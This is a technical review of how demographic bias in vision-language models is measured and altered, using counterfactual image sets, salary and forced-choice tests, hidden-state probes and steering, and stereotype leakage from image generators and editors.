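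In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL, and two older ones on the ten most biased pairs. Qwen3-VL had an average bias of 15.7 points, compared with 23.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 16.2 for InternVL2. Its bias varied widely between pairs; it was 56 points for dentist and dental hygienist but only 5 for pilot and flight attendant. These figures are not comparable with the 3.1-point average above because the pairs were the most biased ones for earlier models.

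Asking each model to remove any bias from its first answer lowered the score slightly in Qwen3-VL, from 15.7 to 13.8, but raised it in the other two models. Asking Qwen3-VL to explain possible biases before answering cut its score to 7.4, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 70%.

### Three kinds of decision about one face

In REFLECT, the test that Chen and colleagues built on FOCUS, models choose between two faces, assign a category to one face, and give a salary in dollars. The models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2, though DeepSeek's answers to the category questions were so repetitive that its results provide little information.

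In the forced choice, a model receives two edited versions of the same photograph, labelled A and B, and must choose the person who appears to earn more, who appears better educated, or who would be more comfortable to ask for directions. Ten versions of a photograph make 45 pairs, so 48 photographs give 2,160 comparisons per question. To stop a preference for the first picture from distorting the results, Chen and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and kept a comparison only if the model chose the same person both times.

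The models favoured men on income and women on approachability. Race also made a difference on income, where Black women lost most of their comparisons and white men won most of theirs. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to favour men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed.

To summarise the strength of these preferences, Chen and colleagues calculated how often each group beat each other group and averaged the distance from 50%. The result is 0 if every pairing is even and 0.5 if one side always wins:

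| Model | Income | Education | Approachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With 48 comparisons per pairing, random choices would give about 0.06, so all of these values are far above chance. In 79% of the pairings in Gemini's income results, one group won more than 90% of the comparisons.

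A one-sided result shows that a preference is consistent, but not that it is large. A model that always estimates $80,000 for the man and $79,500 for the woman would choose the man every time. The other two tasks are better for judging how large a preference is.

For the category questions, the model receives one picture and picks one of six salary brackets or one of four education levels. All four models with usable results assigned men higher average salaries than women, and GPT-5 had the largest gap. The models generally assigned higher salaries to White people than to the other groups. The education answers were less consistent. GPT-5 and Llama chose higher levels for women, while Qwen did so for men.

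The salary recommendation comes closest to a real decision. The model plays a hiring manager and receives an occupation, a short biography and one of the edited portraits. There are 50 biographies per occupation, with names and gendered words removed, and every biography appears with every portrait:

6 occupations × 80 portraits × 50 biographies = 24,000 combinations.

The size and direction of the gaps varied by model and occupation. They were largest for CEOs, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who were not white. Significance tests for Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini give a more modest picture:

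| Model | Occupations with a significant race effect | Occupations with a significant gender effect | All occupations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | All six | Cook | Race only |
| GPT-5 | Doctor | None | Neither |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cook, nurse, teacher | Cook, lawyer | Neither |

The last column can miss real effects, because a gap that favours one group among cooks and another among lawyers partly cancels out. A few very high salaries can also hide a difference. But for GPT-5, only one of 18 tests by occupation (including those for combinations of race and gender) was significant, which is about what chance would produce.

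### Knowing a stereotype and using it

GPT-5 therefore has strong and consistent preferences in the income comparison but no clear ones when it recommends a salary. This difference may come from the prompts. The forced-choice prompt presents the task as a study of stereotypes and instructs the model to estimate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements are socially undesirable. Because men earn more on average and people assume so, choosing the man is a correct answer to that question, and a model could give it without ever treating a woman worse.

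The category question omits that framing and asks for the person's actual salary, based only on appearance. A model could still reasonably use the fact that men earn more on average. The salary recommendation task asks what the candidate should be paid, and neither kind of knowledge justifies a lower offer. Llama's racial differences on this task are therefore the strongest evidence in REFLECT that a model treats people differently because of their faces.

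The tasks differ in more than their prompts. The biography gives the model better evidence than a face, and the forced choice turns small preferences into one-sided results. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the two pictures but telling the model to choose whom to hire. Chen and colleagues tested three wordings of the income question, but these changed only how the prompt described the relationship between the two pictures.

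When models had to justify the salary bracket they chose, 57% of their explanations referred to the context of the photograph, such as the setting. That context is nearly identical in all ten versions, so it cannot explain why the answers differ.

### What to do with refusals

Refusing to judge a stranger's income from a photograph is sensible, but refusals make a model's bias harder to measure. Fraser and Kiritchenko counted each refusal as zero, which shrinks the measured difference between groups. Suppose a model picks the male-dominated job for 90% of men and 60% of women. The scores are 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 0.6. If the model refuses half the questions at random, the gap falls to 0.3, even though its remaining answers are just as biased. miniGPT-4 refused about 40% of the questions about status, so its small gap on them is hard to compare with that of InstructBLIP, which never refused.

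Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of comparisons overall. The rate was 13% for income, 9% for education and 35% for approachability. Refusals made up 87% of the discarded comparisons, and in the rest the model's choice changed after the swap. These rates cover 6,480 comparisons, the number one model would produce, so the other models may have refused more or less often.

Discarding refusals can bias the results if the model doesn't refuse at random, and it may refuse precisely when its answer would be offensive. If 35% of the comparisons are missing and women win 60% of the rest, their win rate over the full set could be anywhere from 39%, if they would have lost every missing comparison, to 74%, if they would have won them all. The approachability results are therefore less secure than those for income. Refusals removed equal shares of men's and women's comparisons, but the share kept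 differed by about 11% between races on approachability, so the racial ranking is particularly doubtful.

Unequal refusal rates are also a finding in themselves. Howard and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused to give keywords for 4.0% of the obese men and 5.9% of the obese women in their images, compared with 0.6% to 1.5% of the other groups. They suspect that a safety filter blocked insulting answers. If so, the filter makes GPT-4o's toxicity scores look better while giving some people worse service. A study should report each group's refusal rate next to its bias score, and show how much the score could change if the missing answers all shifted it in the same direction.

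### Counting scenes instead of responses

Nearly all of the 57 million responses come from the same 13,824 counterfactual sets, or about 4,100 responses per set, so they provide less evidence than 57 million independent responses would. If the generator gave one of the people a scowl, that scowl is in the image every model receives with every prompt. Repeating a question reduces the effect of randomness in the model's wording, but not the effect of peculiarities in the image.

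A standard formula shows how much this matters. If a study has n measurements in clusters of m, and measurements in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the salary task, 48 photographs and 50 biographies give 2,400 combinations, each of which yields one average difference between men and women. If differences from the same photograph have a correlation of 0.2, the 2,400 are worth only 2,400 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 222. If the biography makes no difference at all, they are worth 48.

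The significance tests for the salary task do not fully account for this. They group the ten versions of a photograph that share a biography, but treat the same photograph with another biography as new evidence. The p-values, including those for Llama, are therefore probably too small.

For the forced choices and category questions, Chen and colleagues used a better method, resampling by scene. They drew photographs at random from each occupation, with replacement, until they had as many as before, so some photographs appeared more than once and others not at all. They recalculated the result, repeated the process many times, and took the range that contained 95% of the values. This range will be wide if a finding depends on one or two odd photographs.

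For the forced-choice questions, the range excluded "no difference" for gender in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question, and for race in 10. The category questions gave less consistent results, with the range for the average gap excluding zero in only one of eight combinations for gender and four of eight for race. The male advantage in the salary brackets is therefore much less certain than its appearance in all four models suggests. Chen and colleagues put more weight on a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full spread of answers for each group with the overall spread. Its range excluded zero in all eight cases, but the divergence, like MaxSkew, can never be negative, so it needs a baseline from shuffled labels.

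Resampling cannot account for scenes missing from the dataset. FOCUS covers six occupations, and salary results vary widely even among these. When Chen and colleagues added four photographs of software developers to the category questions, the gender gap in salary was six times as large for Qwen as for GPT-5.

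## Finding demographic bias in hidden states

With an open model, a researcher can calculate the within-set difference from hidden states instead of answers. This can show that the model represents two people differently even when it gives the same answer for both. The researcher can also alter a hidden state and check whether the answer changes, which helps locate the source of a biased answer.

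### From pairs of pictures to a direction

To find a direction for gender, a researcher runs the woman's and the man's version of each scene through the model with the same prompt, and records the hidden state h at one layer and one token. The within-set difference d(s) is then the woman's vector minus the man's. The average over S scenes, scaled to length 1, is the attribute direction u:

v = (1/S) Σ d(s)

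u = v / ‖v‖

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same subtraction and scaling for pairs of inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute.

A real hidden state contains thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two is enough to show how the scene cancels.

| Scene | Woman | Man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (5, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
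| Office | (1, 4) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Park | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | (1, 3) |

The first number depends mostly on the scene, since it is 4 or 5 in the kitchen and 0 or 1 in the office. Subtraction removes the scene's contribution. The average difference is (1, 2), which has length √5, so u is about (0.45, 0.89).

The scene does not cancel in an ordinary photo collection. Suppose again that 60% of the women are in kitchens and 20% in offices, these percentages are reversed for the men, and everyone else is in a park. The average hidden state is then (3.8, 3.2) for the women and (1.2, 2.0) for the men. Their difference, (2.6, 1.2), points about 39 degrees away from (1, 2) because it partly reflects the change from an office to a kitchen.

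Even with matched pairs, a single direction may poorly summarize the differences between images. In the table, the difference between the woman and the man is larger in the park than in the office. Researchers should therefore report how closely the difference in each scene matches the average.

The choice of token affects what the direction means. In most of these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the image comes before the question, the hidden states of the image tokens are the same whatever the question is, so a direction found there describes how the model represents the picture. The last token of the prompt comes after both, and the model calculates the first word of its answer from that token's hidden state. A direction found there may describe the coming answer more than the person.

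### Probes and their controls

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict an attribute from a model's hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. For gender, it is usually a logistic regression:

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights also form a direction, which can differ from the average difference because they are trained to separate the groups as well as possible.

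Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained probes on 200 images of people whose gender was visible. On images left out of training, the probes were 97% accurate at layer 4 and 94.5% accurate at layer 16. The difference is only five images, so it is not evidence that gender becomes harder to read in later layers.

High accuracy on the training images would mean very little. When a hidden state has more numbers than there are images, a probe can almost always separate the training images perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Several controls guard against false findings:

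- Shuffle the labels within each pair and train the probe again. Its accuracy on new images should fall to about 50%. Shuffling also gives a baseline for the length of the average difference, which, like MaxSkew, can never be negative.
- Keep all versions of a scene on the same side of the split between training and test images. Otherwise the probe may rely on details that it learned from another version of the same picture.
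- When altering hidden states along u, repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. Any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

### Why readable gender is not yet bias

A successful probe shows only that the model recognises gender. Showing bias takes a further step. Let f be a judgement that gender should not affect, such as a recommended salary for someone with a given biography. The researcher moves the hidden state a distance β along the attribute direction and calculates

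Δ = f(h + βu) − f(h).

If Δ is clearly larger than it is for random directions, information about gender affects the recommended salary.

The result depends on choosing a suitable f. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked models questions such as whether a photograph showed a female firefighter. One version named the person's labelled gender and the other named the opposite gender. They then blended the first version's hidden states at one layer into the second version's and measured how the model's preference for "yes" changed.

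Swapping the gender in the question had about 40 times as much effect on InternVL3.5 as on the older LLaVA-1.5 7B (4.94 compared with 0.12, on a logarithmic scale). A model that reads the picture correctly should answer "yes" to one version of the question and "no" to the other, so a large difference is mostly a sign of accuracy. The newer model may just be better at checking the person's gender. The experiment also changes the prompt and not the picture, so it does not measure a within-set difference.

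Of the six layers Zhao and colleagues compared in LLaVA-1.5 7B, layer 16 had the second-largest effect when they replaced its hidden states. But when they scaled down some of that layer's weights, the model's answers hardly changed. The layer where replacing hidden states has the most effect is therefore not necessarily the best one to modify.

### Asking about society instead of the person

In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested open models on images from PAIRS and SocialCounterfactuals. They asked, for example, which gender in our society could do a better job as a computer scientist, and offered options such as "male", "female", "both" and "equal". Each model answered with no picture, with a picture of a man or a woman, and with both pictures. They measured fairness as the share of answers such as "both" or "equal". On the gender questions for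 PAIRS, this share was 55% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 77% for LLaVA-NeXT-13B and 75% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Lan and colleagues estimated what a model would have answered at an earlier layer by passing that layer's vectors directly to the model's output step. By this measure, fairness fluctuated from layer to layer, peaked before the last layer and then dropped suddenly. Their curves cover only the last ten layers, which are the final quarter of the 40 in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, although they describe the peak as being in the intermediate layers. The last layers also put the vector into the form that the output step needs, so an answer estimated from an earlier layer may differ for reasons unrelated to fairness.

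The prompts are a bigger problem because they ask about groups in general and tell the model that a picture is "for reference, but not as strong evidence". So the score barely measures how the model treats the person shown. A model that always answers "both" would score 100%, even if it recommended lower salaries for women. If it answered "male" to every picture, it would score zero, even though its within-set difference would be zero. One template asks which group is more likely to commit crimes. Men commit most crimes, so "equal" is wrong if the model takes this as a factual question about gender.

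The tests with one picture do allow a comparison within a set. LLaVA-NeXT-13B gave far fewer fair answers when it received only a picture of a man or of a woman, and it chose the gender in the picture more often. It may have misunderstood the question and answered about the picture instead of society, in which case these answers don't show a stereotype.

Lan and colleagues make a better case for looking beyond a model's answer when they examine its probabilities. They compared the probabilities for the male and female options with an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for an exact match. LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored 0.20 on PAIRS, about what a consistent 80–20 split would produce. A model can therefore answer "both" most of the time and still give one gender a much higher probability than the other. The divergence does not show which gender gets the higher probability,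 or whether that changes from one job to the next.

Lan and colleagues also tried to correct the hidden states. They separately averaged the vectors that led to "fair" and "biased" answers, then removed the biased direction and reinforced the fair one. Using directions taken from the other image set, fairness rose from 77% to 84% in LLaVA-NeXT-13B and from 75% to 86% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But they sorted the vectors by answer, not by the person shown, so the fair direction may mostly represent the word "equal". When one setting was too low, Qwen2.5-VL gave the answer "Fair fair." to a question about computer scientists.

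### Comparing image patches with words

The kitchen experiment by Marin-Llobet and colleagues used a measure that they call the Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS. It starts with 21 female words, such as "mother", and 21 male ones, such as "father". A method called LatentLens converts the hidden state of each image token into the same space as the words. LALS then finds the k nearest words by cosine similarity and takes their average label:

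LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ gᵢ

Here t is the token, ℓ is the layer, k is 20, and gᵢ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 14 of the nearest words are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction.

The matched kitchen scenes, and similar ones on a building site, served as controls. Across ten images without people, the average score was 0.001. Randomly shuffling the word labels removed 98% of the signal. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues applied their probe to pictures of workers whose gender was hidden, its predictions correlated moderately with LALS (0.52). The probe was trained on images rather than word lists, so the agreement supports both methods, though they do not measure exactly the same thing.

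The study's main images are these pictures of workers whose gender is hidden, 60 for each of 15 occupations. They don't show the same scene with people of different demographics, so there is no within-set difference to measure. If a picture of a florist leans female, the reason must be something like the job, the flowers or the clothes.

How LALS changed across layers depended on the occupation. For firefighters and construction workers, the scores leaned male from the first layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply, in several cases ending on the male side. When the models had to guess these workers' gender, they mostly answered male. Scores for nurses and makeup artists also fell in the late layers but stayed female. All four models showed this pattern, though it was milder in LLaVA.

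Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret the late fall as a filter that suppresses female associations before the model answers. Another explanation is that the information about gender may already have passed from the image tokens to other tokens. The answer comes from the last token of the prompt, so an image token can affect it only while later tokens are still drawing on that image token, and whatever the image token contains after the last layer has no effect. Measuring the last prompt token at each layer would help to check this explanation, which does not account for why the male signal persists.

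Two comparisons help narrow down the source of the pattern. The base version of Qwen2-VL, which had no instruction training, showed a weaker form of the pattern, so instruction training probably strengthened it but did not create it. When the instruction-trained version received only occupation names, with no picture, the female signal for "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew in the late layers instead of falling.

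Clothing colour also had a large effect. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of a construction worker's hat or a nurse's scrubs and measured LALS at layer 8 of Qwen2-VL. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal, and pink scrubs produced more than twice the female signal of blue scrubs. If an image generator dresses women in pink more often than men, the attribute direction will include colour. A researcher can check for this by changing only the colour and measuring how far the hidden state moves along u.

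### Removing mentions of race

Reading hidden states cannot show whether the model uses the information, so several studies alter them. Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, removed a direction from LLaVA-1.5 so that it would comment less on people's race or body type. If r is a hidden state and u is a direction of length 1, the new state is

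r′ = r − (u · r)u.

This subtracts the part of r that lies along u. In the invented example, it moves both the woman and the man in the kitchen to (2.8, −1.4), so no later computation can distinguish them. In the office, the woman moves to (−0.8, 0.4) and the man to (−1.2, 0.6). A small difference remains because the office pair did not differ exactly along u.

Ratzlaff and colleagues did not find their direction by comparing versions of a scene. For race, they averaged the hidden states for SocialCounterfactuals images with the question "What is the race of the person in the image". They then subtracted the average for unrelated images and instructions from a general training set. If a hidden state is roughly the sum of one part for the picture and one for the prompt, the result is

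(generated portraits − ordinary pictures) + (question about race − other instructions).

The first group includes people of every race in the dataset, so differences between races mostly cancel. The direction therefore probably has more to do with whether the model is about to name a race than with whether a person looks Black or white. It also includes differences in scene, because the two groups contain different pictures. A cleaner contrast for this purpose would use the same pictures in both groups and change only the question.

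The method still reduced mentions of the target attributes, by 62% on average in a count of word pairs and by 57% in GPT-4o's count. Ratzlaff and colleagues calculated a direction at each of 32 layers, picked the best by hand using five examples, and removed it throughout the model. The probability of the words "Black" and "Asian" fell most. GPT-4o judged that 71.8% of the altered model's responses matched the picture, compared with 70.5% before, so the change did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The researchers did not test a random direction for comparison, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to remove more than half the mentions of race without reducing accuracy.

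A model can mention demographic attributes less often without judging people more fairly. It could stop writing "Asian" and still recommend a lower salary for an Asian candidate, and readers would then have less indication of why. Ratzlaff and colleagues measured only mentions. To test whether judgements also change, a researcher could give the altered model the salary task from REFLECT and see whether the differences within each set shrink. Xiao and colleagues raise a similar doubt about removing directions in general, because bias in hidden states does not always match bias in outputs.

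### Changing which gender the model names

Marin-Llobet and colleagues altered hidden states in two ways. In the first, they subtracted the average embedding of male words from that of female words and removed the resulting direction from every image token at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. They asked the model to guess the worker's gender in 20 pictures for each of seven occupations.

| Occupation | "Female" answers before | "Female" answers after |
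|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

With so few pictures, the change for librarians amounts to only two answers. The seven-picture drop for nurses is more convincing.

Second, they subtracted the average hidden state for pictures of visible men from the average for visible women, then added the resulting direction to the hidden states for pictures of florists and other workers whom the models usually called male. In the middle layers of Qwen2-VL, this raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%. In LLaVA, the share reached about 97%, though adding more of the direction damaged the text. A random vector of the same size changed the share by only a few points. They did not run this control for removing a direction, so damage to the hidden states could still explain part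 of the first result.

Adding the direction in late layers had no effect, which fits the idea that the image tokens have already passed on their information by then. But the hidden states are several times larger there, so the same addition changes them proportionally less.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the directions affect how the models perceive gender. They do not show that perceived gender affects any other judgement. To test that, someone would have to add the female direction and then ask about salary or competence. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also acknowledge that making every worker female does not cure bias, because it only replaces one default with another.

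### Changing a judgement

An average can hide this kind of replacement. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, asked models to make choices such as which of two people is the doctor. For each occupation o, they calculated

Δ(o) = share of stereotypical choices − share of counter-stereotypical choices.

A model with a Δ of 0.4 for doctors and −0.4 for nurses favours men in both jobs, but its average Δ is zero. The average absolute value, 0.4 in this case, is the better measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that existing steering methods lowered the plain average but often raised the average absolute value. Their method uses reinforcement learning to find small changes to hidden states that reduce the average absolute value directly.

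Xiao and colleagues used directions to change a model's choice of occupation. They trained probes on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. Their method moves the model's visual hidden states for a picture towards each of the other groups, without editing the picture, and combines the resulting predictions. If this turned a man's representation into exactly that of the matching woman, and vice versa, a simple average of the predictions would be the same for both pictures. In practice, the method reduced gender bias on GenderBias-VL by 61% on average.

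This is more relevant to bias than a drop in mentions, because the person's gender should not affect which occupation the model chooses. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the directions, because the method also gives more weight to confident predictions and picks the layer where the predictions disagree most. The directions may also include features such as hairstyle, because the FairFace photographs are not matched.

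An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, looked for individual features instead of one direction. Their method, DebiasLens, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original. Training roughly minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where v is the original vector, v̂ is the reconstruction, zⱼ are the numbers in the longer list, and λ sets how strongly to favour zeros. The hope is that each number, called a neuron, will represent one recognisable feature.

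An and colleagues trained the image autoencoder on FairFace and looked for neurons that were active for at least 90% of the faces in one group but less than 90% in every other group. For each group, they switched off the neuron with the highest average activity and blended the reconstruction with the original vector, giving the reconstruction a weight of 60%.

They also ran a valuable control in which they switched off random neurons instead. The table gives MaxSkew@1000, multiplied by 100 as in the paper, for CLIP's image searches with this 60% blend.

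| Bias measured | Random neurons off | Matching social neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Age | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| Race | 61.0 | 55.8 |

The age and race neurons clearly did better than random ones, but the gender neurons barely did. Gender skew in the unmodified model was roughly 20, so most of the improvement for gender came from passing the image through the autoencoder. Using only the reconstruction lowered the skew further but also cut CLIP's accuracy on an easy object-recognition test from 99.5% to 59.1%. The model may therefore look fairer because it lost information of every kind.

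In the generative model InternVL2, "yes" answers differed significantly between men and women on some questions, and the same method reduced the share of such questions by 40% to 50%. The questions included some about skills, such as working under pressure, so the test covered judgements about people. The random-neuron control was run only on CLIP, and its gender result there is a reason to run it on InternVL2 too. An and colleagues did not use counterfactual sets to choose the neurons. Such sets would let them look for neurons whose activations change when the person changes but not when only the scene does.

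Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular part of a model. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied it to GLIP, a model that finds objects in photographs. They measured how often GLIP reported objects that were not there, and added up the differences between photographs of men and photographs of women across all object types. The total was 1.43 on COCO photographs. Comparing random halves of the photographs of men gave 0.28, and doing the same for women gave 0.36, so chance explains only a small part of the total. GLIP was more likely to wrongly report indoor objects in photographs of women and vehicles in photographs of men.

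Let B(x, z) be this bias score when the model receives input x and one of its components has the values z. If x₀ and z₀ are the originals, and x₁ and z₁ come from photographs with the person masked out, then

direct effect = B(x₁, z₀) − B(x₀, z₀)

indirect effect = B(x₀, z₁) − B(x₀, z₀).

The direct effect is the result of changing the input but not the component, and the indirect effect is the result of changing only the component. Masking the person lowered the bias score by 33% on COCO and by 13% on the smaller PASCAL-Sentence dataset. Changing only the attention heads in the image network produced about 53% of the masking effect. Replacing gendered words in the text input with "person" lowered the score by 15% on COCO and 6% on PASCAL-Sentence.

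Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute more than text to the bias in GLIP. GenderBias-VL provides evidence that stereotypes in generative models come mostly from the language model. These findings are compatible because GLIP does not write answers and its text input is little more than a list of objects, so there is less language for a stereotype to come from.

Masking a person also removes much more than gender. A detector that can't find someone's hands may be less likely to falsely detect a handbag or a baseball bat in them. Counterfactual sets would allow a narrower test. A researcher could run the man's picture through the model but replace one component's values with those from the woman's version of the same scene. Any change in the output would then come from the differences between the two pictures, which are limited to gender only if the image generator changed nothing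 else.

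## Stereotypes that enter through the image generator

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, and the captions leave out most of what the pictures show. If photographs captioned "woman" often show long hair, jewellery and a smile, the generator has little information about which of these the word refers to, so it learns to draw them all together. A researcher who then changes "man" to "woman" in a prompt may also get different clothes, a different expression or a different room. These unrequested changes are called stereotype leakage.

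*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared the objects in images generated from masculine and feminine versions of the same prompts, and scored each object from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). In Stable Diffusion 2.0, suspenders, fedoras and bow ties scored 1, while veils scored 0, bikinis 0.01 and shawls 0.02. Gender-neutral prompts produced objects more similar to those from the masculine prompts than to those from the feminine ones. A base picture of "a person" may therefore already contain objects the generator associates with men, which remain when a researcher makes a female version.

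Sharing attention weights between versions, as in SocialCounterfactuals, reduces leakage but cannot rule it out. Stable Diffusion's text encoder computes each word's vector partly from the words before it, so "football" has a different vector after "Indian male" than after "White male". Sharing the weights makes the same parts of the picture draw on "football" in both versions, but the vector they receive is still different.

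### How leakage adds up

Let D be the average within-set difference for some output, such as the probability of a "yes". If each cue has a separate effect on the model, then

D = τ + Σ Δₖβₖ

where τ is the response to the intended cue, Δₖ is the average change in another cue k between the two versions, and βₖ is the model's sensitivity to that cue. The changes Δₖ come from the image set and the sensitivities βₖ come from the model.

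Suppose a researcher asks vision-language models whether each person looks approachable. The generator has drawn the women smiling in 70% of scenes and the men in 40%, and a smile raises the probability of "yes" by 0.10. Leakage then adds 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 to the difference in that probability between women and men. The table shows how this changes the measured difference for four models that respond differently to gender (all numbers are invented).

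| Response to gender alone | Leakage | Measured difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | A bias appears where there is none |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | The bias looks larger |
| −0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | The bias disappears |
| −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | The bias changes direction |

Testing every model on the same images does not make the comparison fair, because a model that ignores smiles would have no leakage at all. Smiling is a realistic example because, in CausalFace, it changed CLIP's scores more than age did. Changing only the colour of a nurse's scrubs or a builder's hat also strongly affected the gender signal in Qwen2-VL's hidden states.

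The formula also assumes that a smile has the same effect on everyone's score. Suppose that smiling adds 0.15 for women and 0.05 for men, and that unsmiling men and women score the same. The measured difference is then 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.085. If both groups smiled 40% of the time, it would be 0.04, and if both smiled 70% of the time, it would be 0.07. Leakage accounts for 0.045 or 0.015 of the difference, depending on which rate the researcher uses as the standard. The rest is a real difference in how the model treats smiling women and smiling men. CLIP seems to behave a little like this, because smiling raised several of its scores most steeply for Black women. In such cases, a study has to state the expression at which it compares the groups.

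### Leakage in SocialCounterfactuals

The clearest case in SocialCounterfactuals is the football players, who play American football in the White, Black and Latino versions and soccer in the Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern versions. Howard and colleagues suggest this is because "football" usually means soccer in countries where most people belong to the latter three groups. The change of sport affects 9 of the 15 comparisons between two races. The other six, such as White with Black or Indian with Asian, keep the sport the same, so a researcher could still use them.

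An occupation can also override the requested gender, as it did in prompts for male midwives and maids. Stable Diffusion also had some trouble generating female priests, but only when they were meant to be Middle Eastern or Latino. If the generator draws a man for those two groups and a woman for the other four, gender confounds the comparison between races.

When the generator gives the stated race to a barber's client instead of the barber, the barber looks much the same in each version while the client changes. The difference between the model's responses then reflects the client's race and may not reflect the barber's at all.

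### Stereotypes that every version shares

Most of the computer programmers in SocialCounterfactuals wear glasses. If everyone in a set wears them, Δₖ is zero for glasses, so glasses don't contribute to the within-set difference. Howard and colleagues also noticed that most umpires, security guards and opera singers looked overweight, and that farmers of every race had darker skin than usual.

Shared stereotypes can still distort the results. Strong occupational cues may push the probability of an answer so close to 1 that changing the person barely affects it. Suppose that changing the person adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "programmer". In a picture where the probability was 0.50, it rises to 0.62, but in one where glasses and a screen full of code had already raised it to 0.98, it rises only to 0.988. A researcher comparing probabilities would find a large bias in the first picture and almost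 none in the second, even though the log-odds changed by the same amount in both.

In the farmer sets, if the White farmer's skin is darker than usual, the contrast between the White and Black farmers may be weaker than in other sets. A smaller racial difference for farming could then reflect the images instead of the vision-language model's associations with farmers. The generator also stereotyped accountants, economists, engineers and attorneys alike, as people in formal clothes, and Howard and colleagues found them hard to tell apart. A result for "engineers" may therefore reflect how the model responds to people in formal clothes in general.

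### What portrait editors change without being asked

Newer editors start from a real photograph, so they generate less from scratch, but they still make unrequested changes. Seo and colleagues audited three open editors using one portrait for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Half of the 20 instructions concerned occupations, and the rest concerned situations such as using a wheelchair, ageing or receiving free meals. None specified a change of race, skin tone or gender.

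The AI judges found lighter skin in 72% to 75% of the results for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. They also rated the person's race as at least ambiguous after 14% of edits to Indian portraits, compared with 1% for White portraits. When instructed to show a Black woman as a senior executive, the image generator changed her skin from deep brown to medium tan and altered the texture of her hair.

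Some of the gap between groups may come from the scale, because pale skin has less room to become paler. New lighting could also explain some of the change, since many of the instructions imply a new setting. And the 720 edited images for each race were made from only 12 faces. But human raters also found a difference between races.

Seo and colleagues also report that two of the editors gave people the gender stereotypically associated with their occupation in 84% and 86% of cases. This is much weaker evidence of leakage, because 40 of the 50 prompts contain a pronoun that reveals the expected answer, as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." An editor that only followed the pronouns could produce most of the effect.

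Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, counted unrequested changes. They gave six editing models 1,066 celebrity photographs and instructions in series of four, such as adding a hat, changing the hair colour or turning the head. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to record eight features before and after each edit, including hairstyle, beard, glasses and head position. They counted any change to a feature that the instruction did not mention as an overedit.

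Five of the editors averaged between 14 and 28 overedits per 100 instructions. The sixth, FLUX.1-dev, made 64 to 68 and often turned the photographs into cartoon-like images. Some overedits followed a pattern. For example, when asked for a bob cut, several editors also made the hair straight or brown. Nair and colleagues attribute this to features that usually appear together in the training pictures, which also causes leakage in Stable Diffusion.

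Overedits were more common for men and older people, and especially for dark-skinned men. When changing hair, Nano Banana made 32 overedits per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and no more than about 15 for any other group. These figures are for the version based on Gemini 2.5, while FOCUS used its successor.

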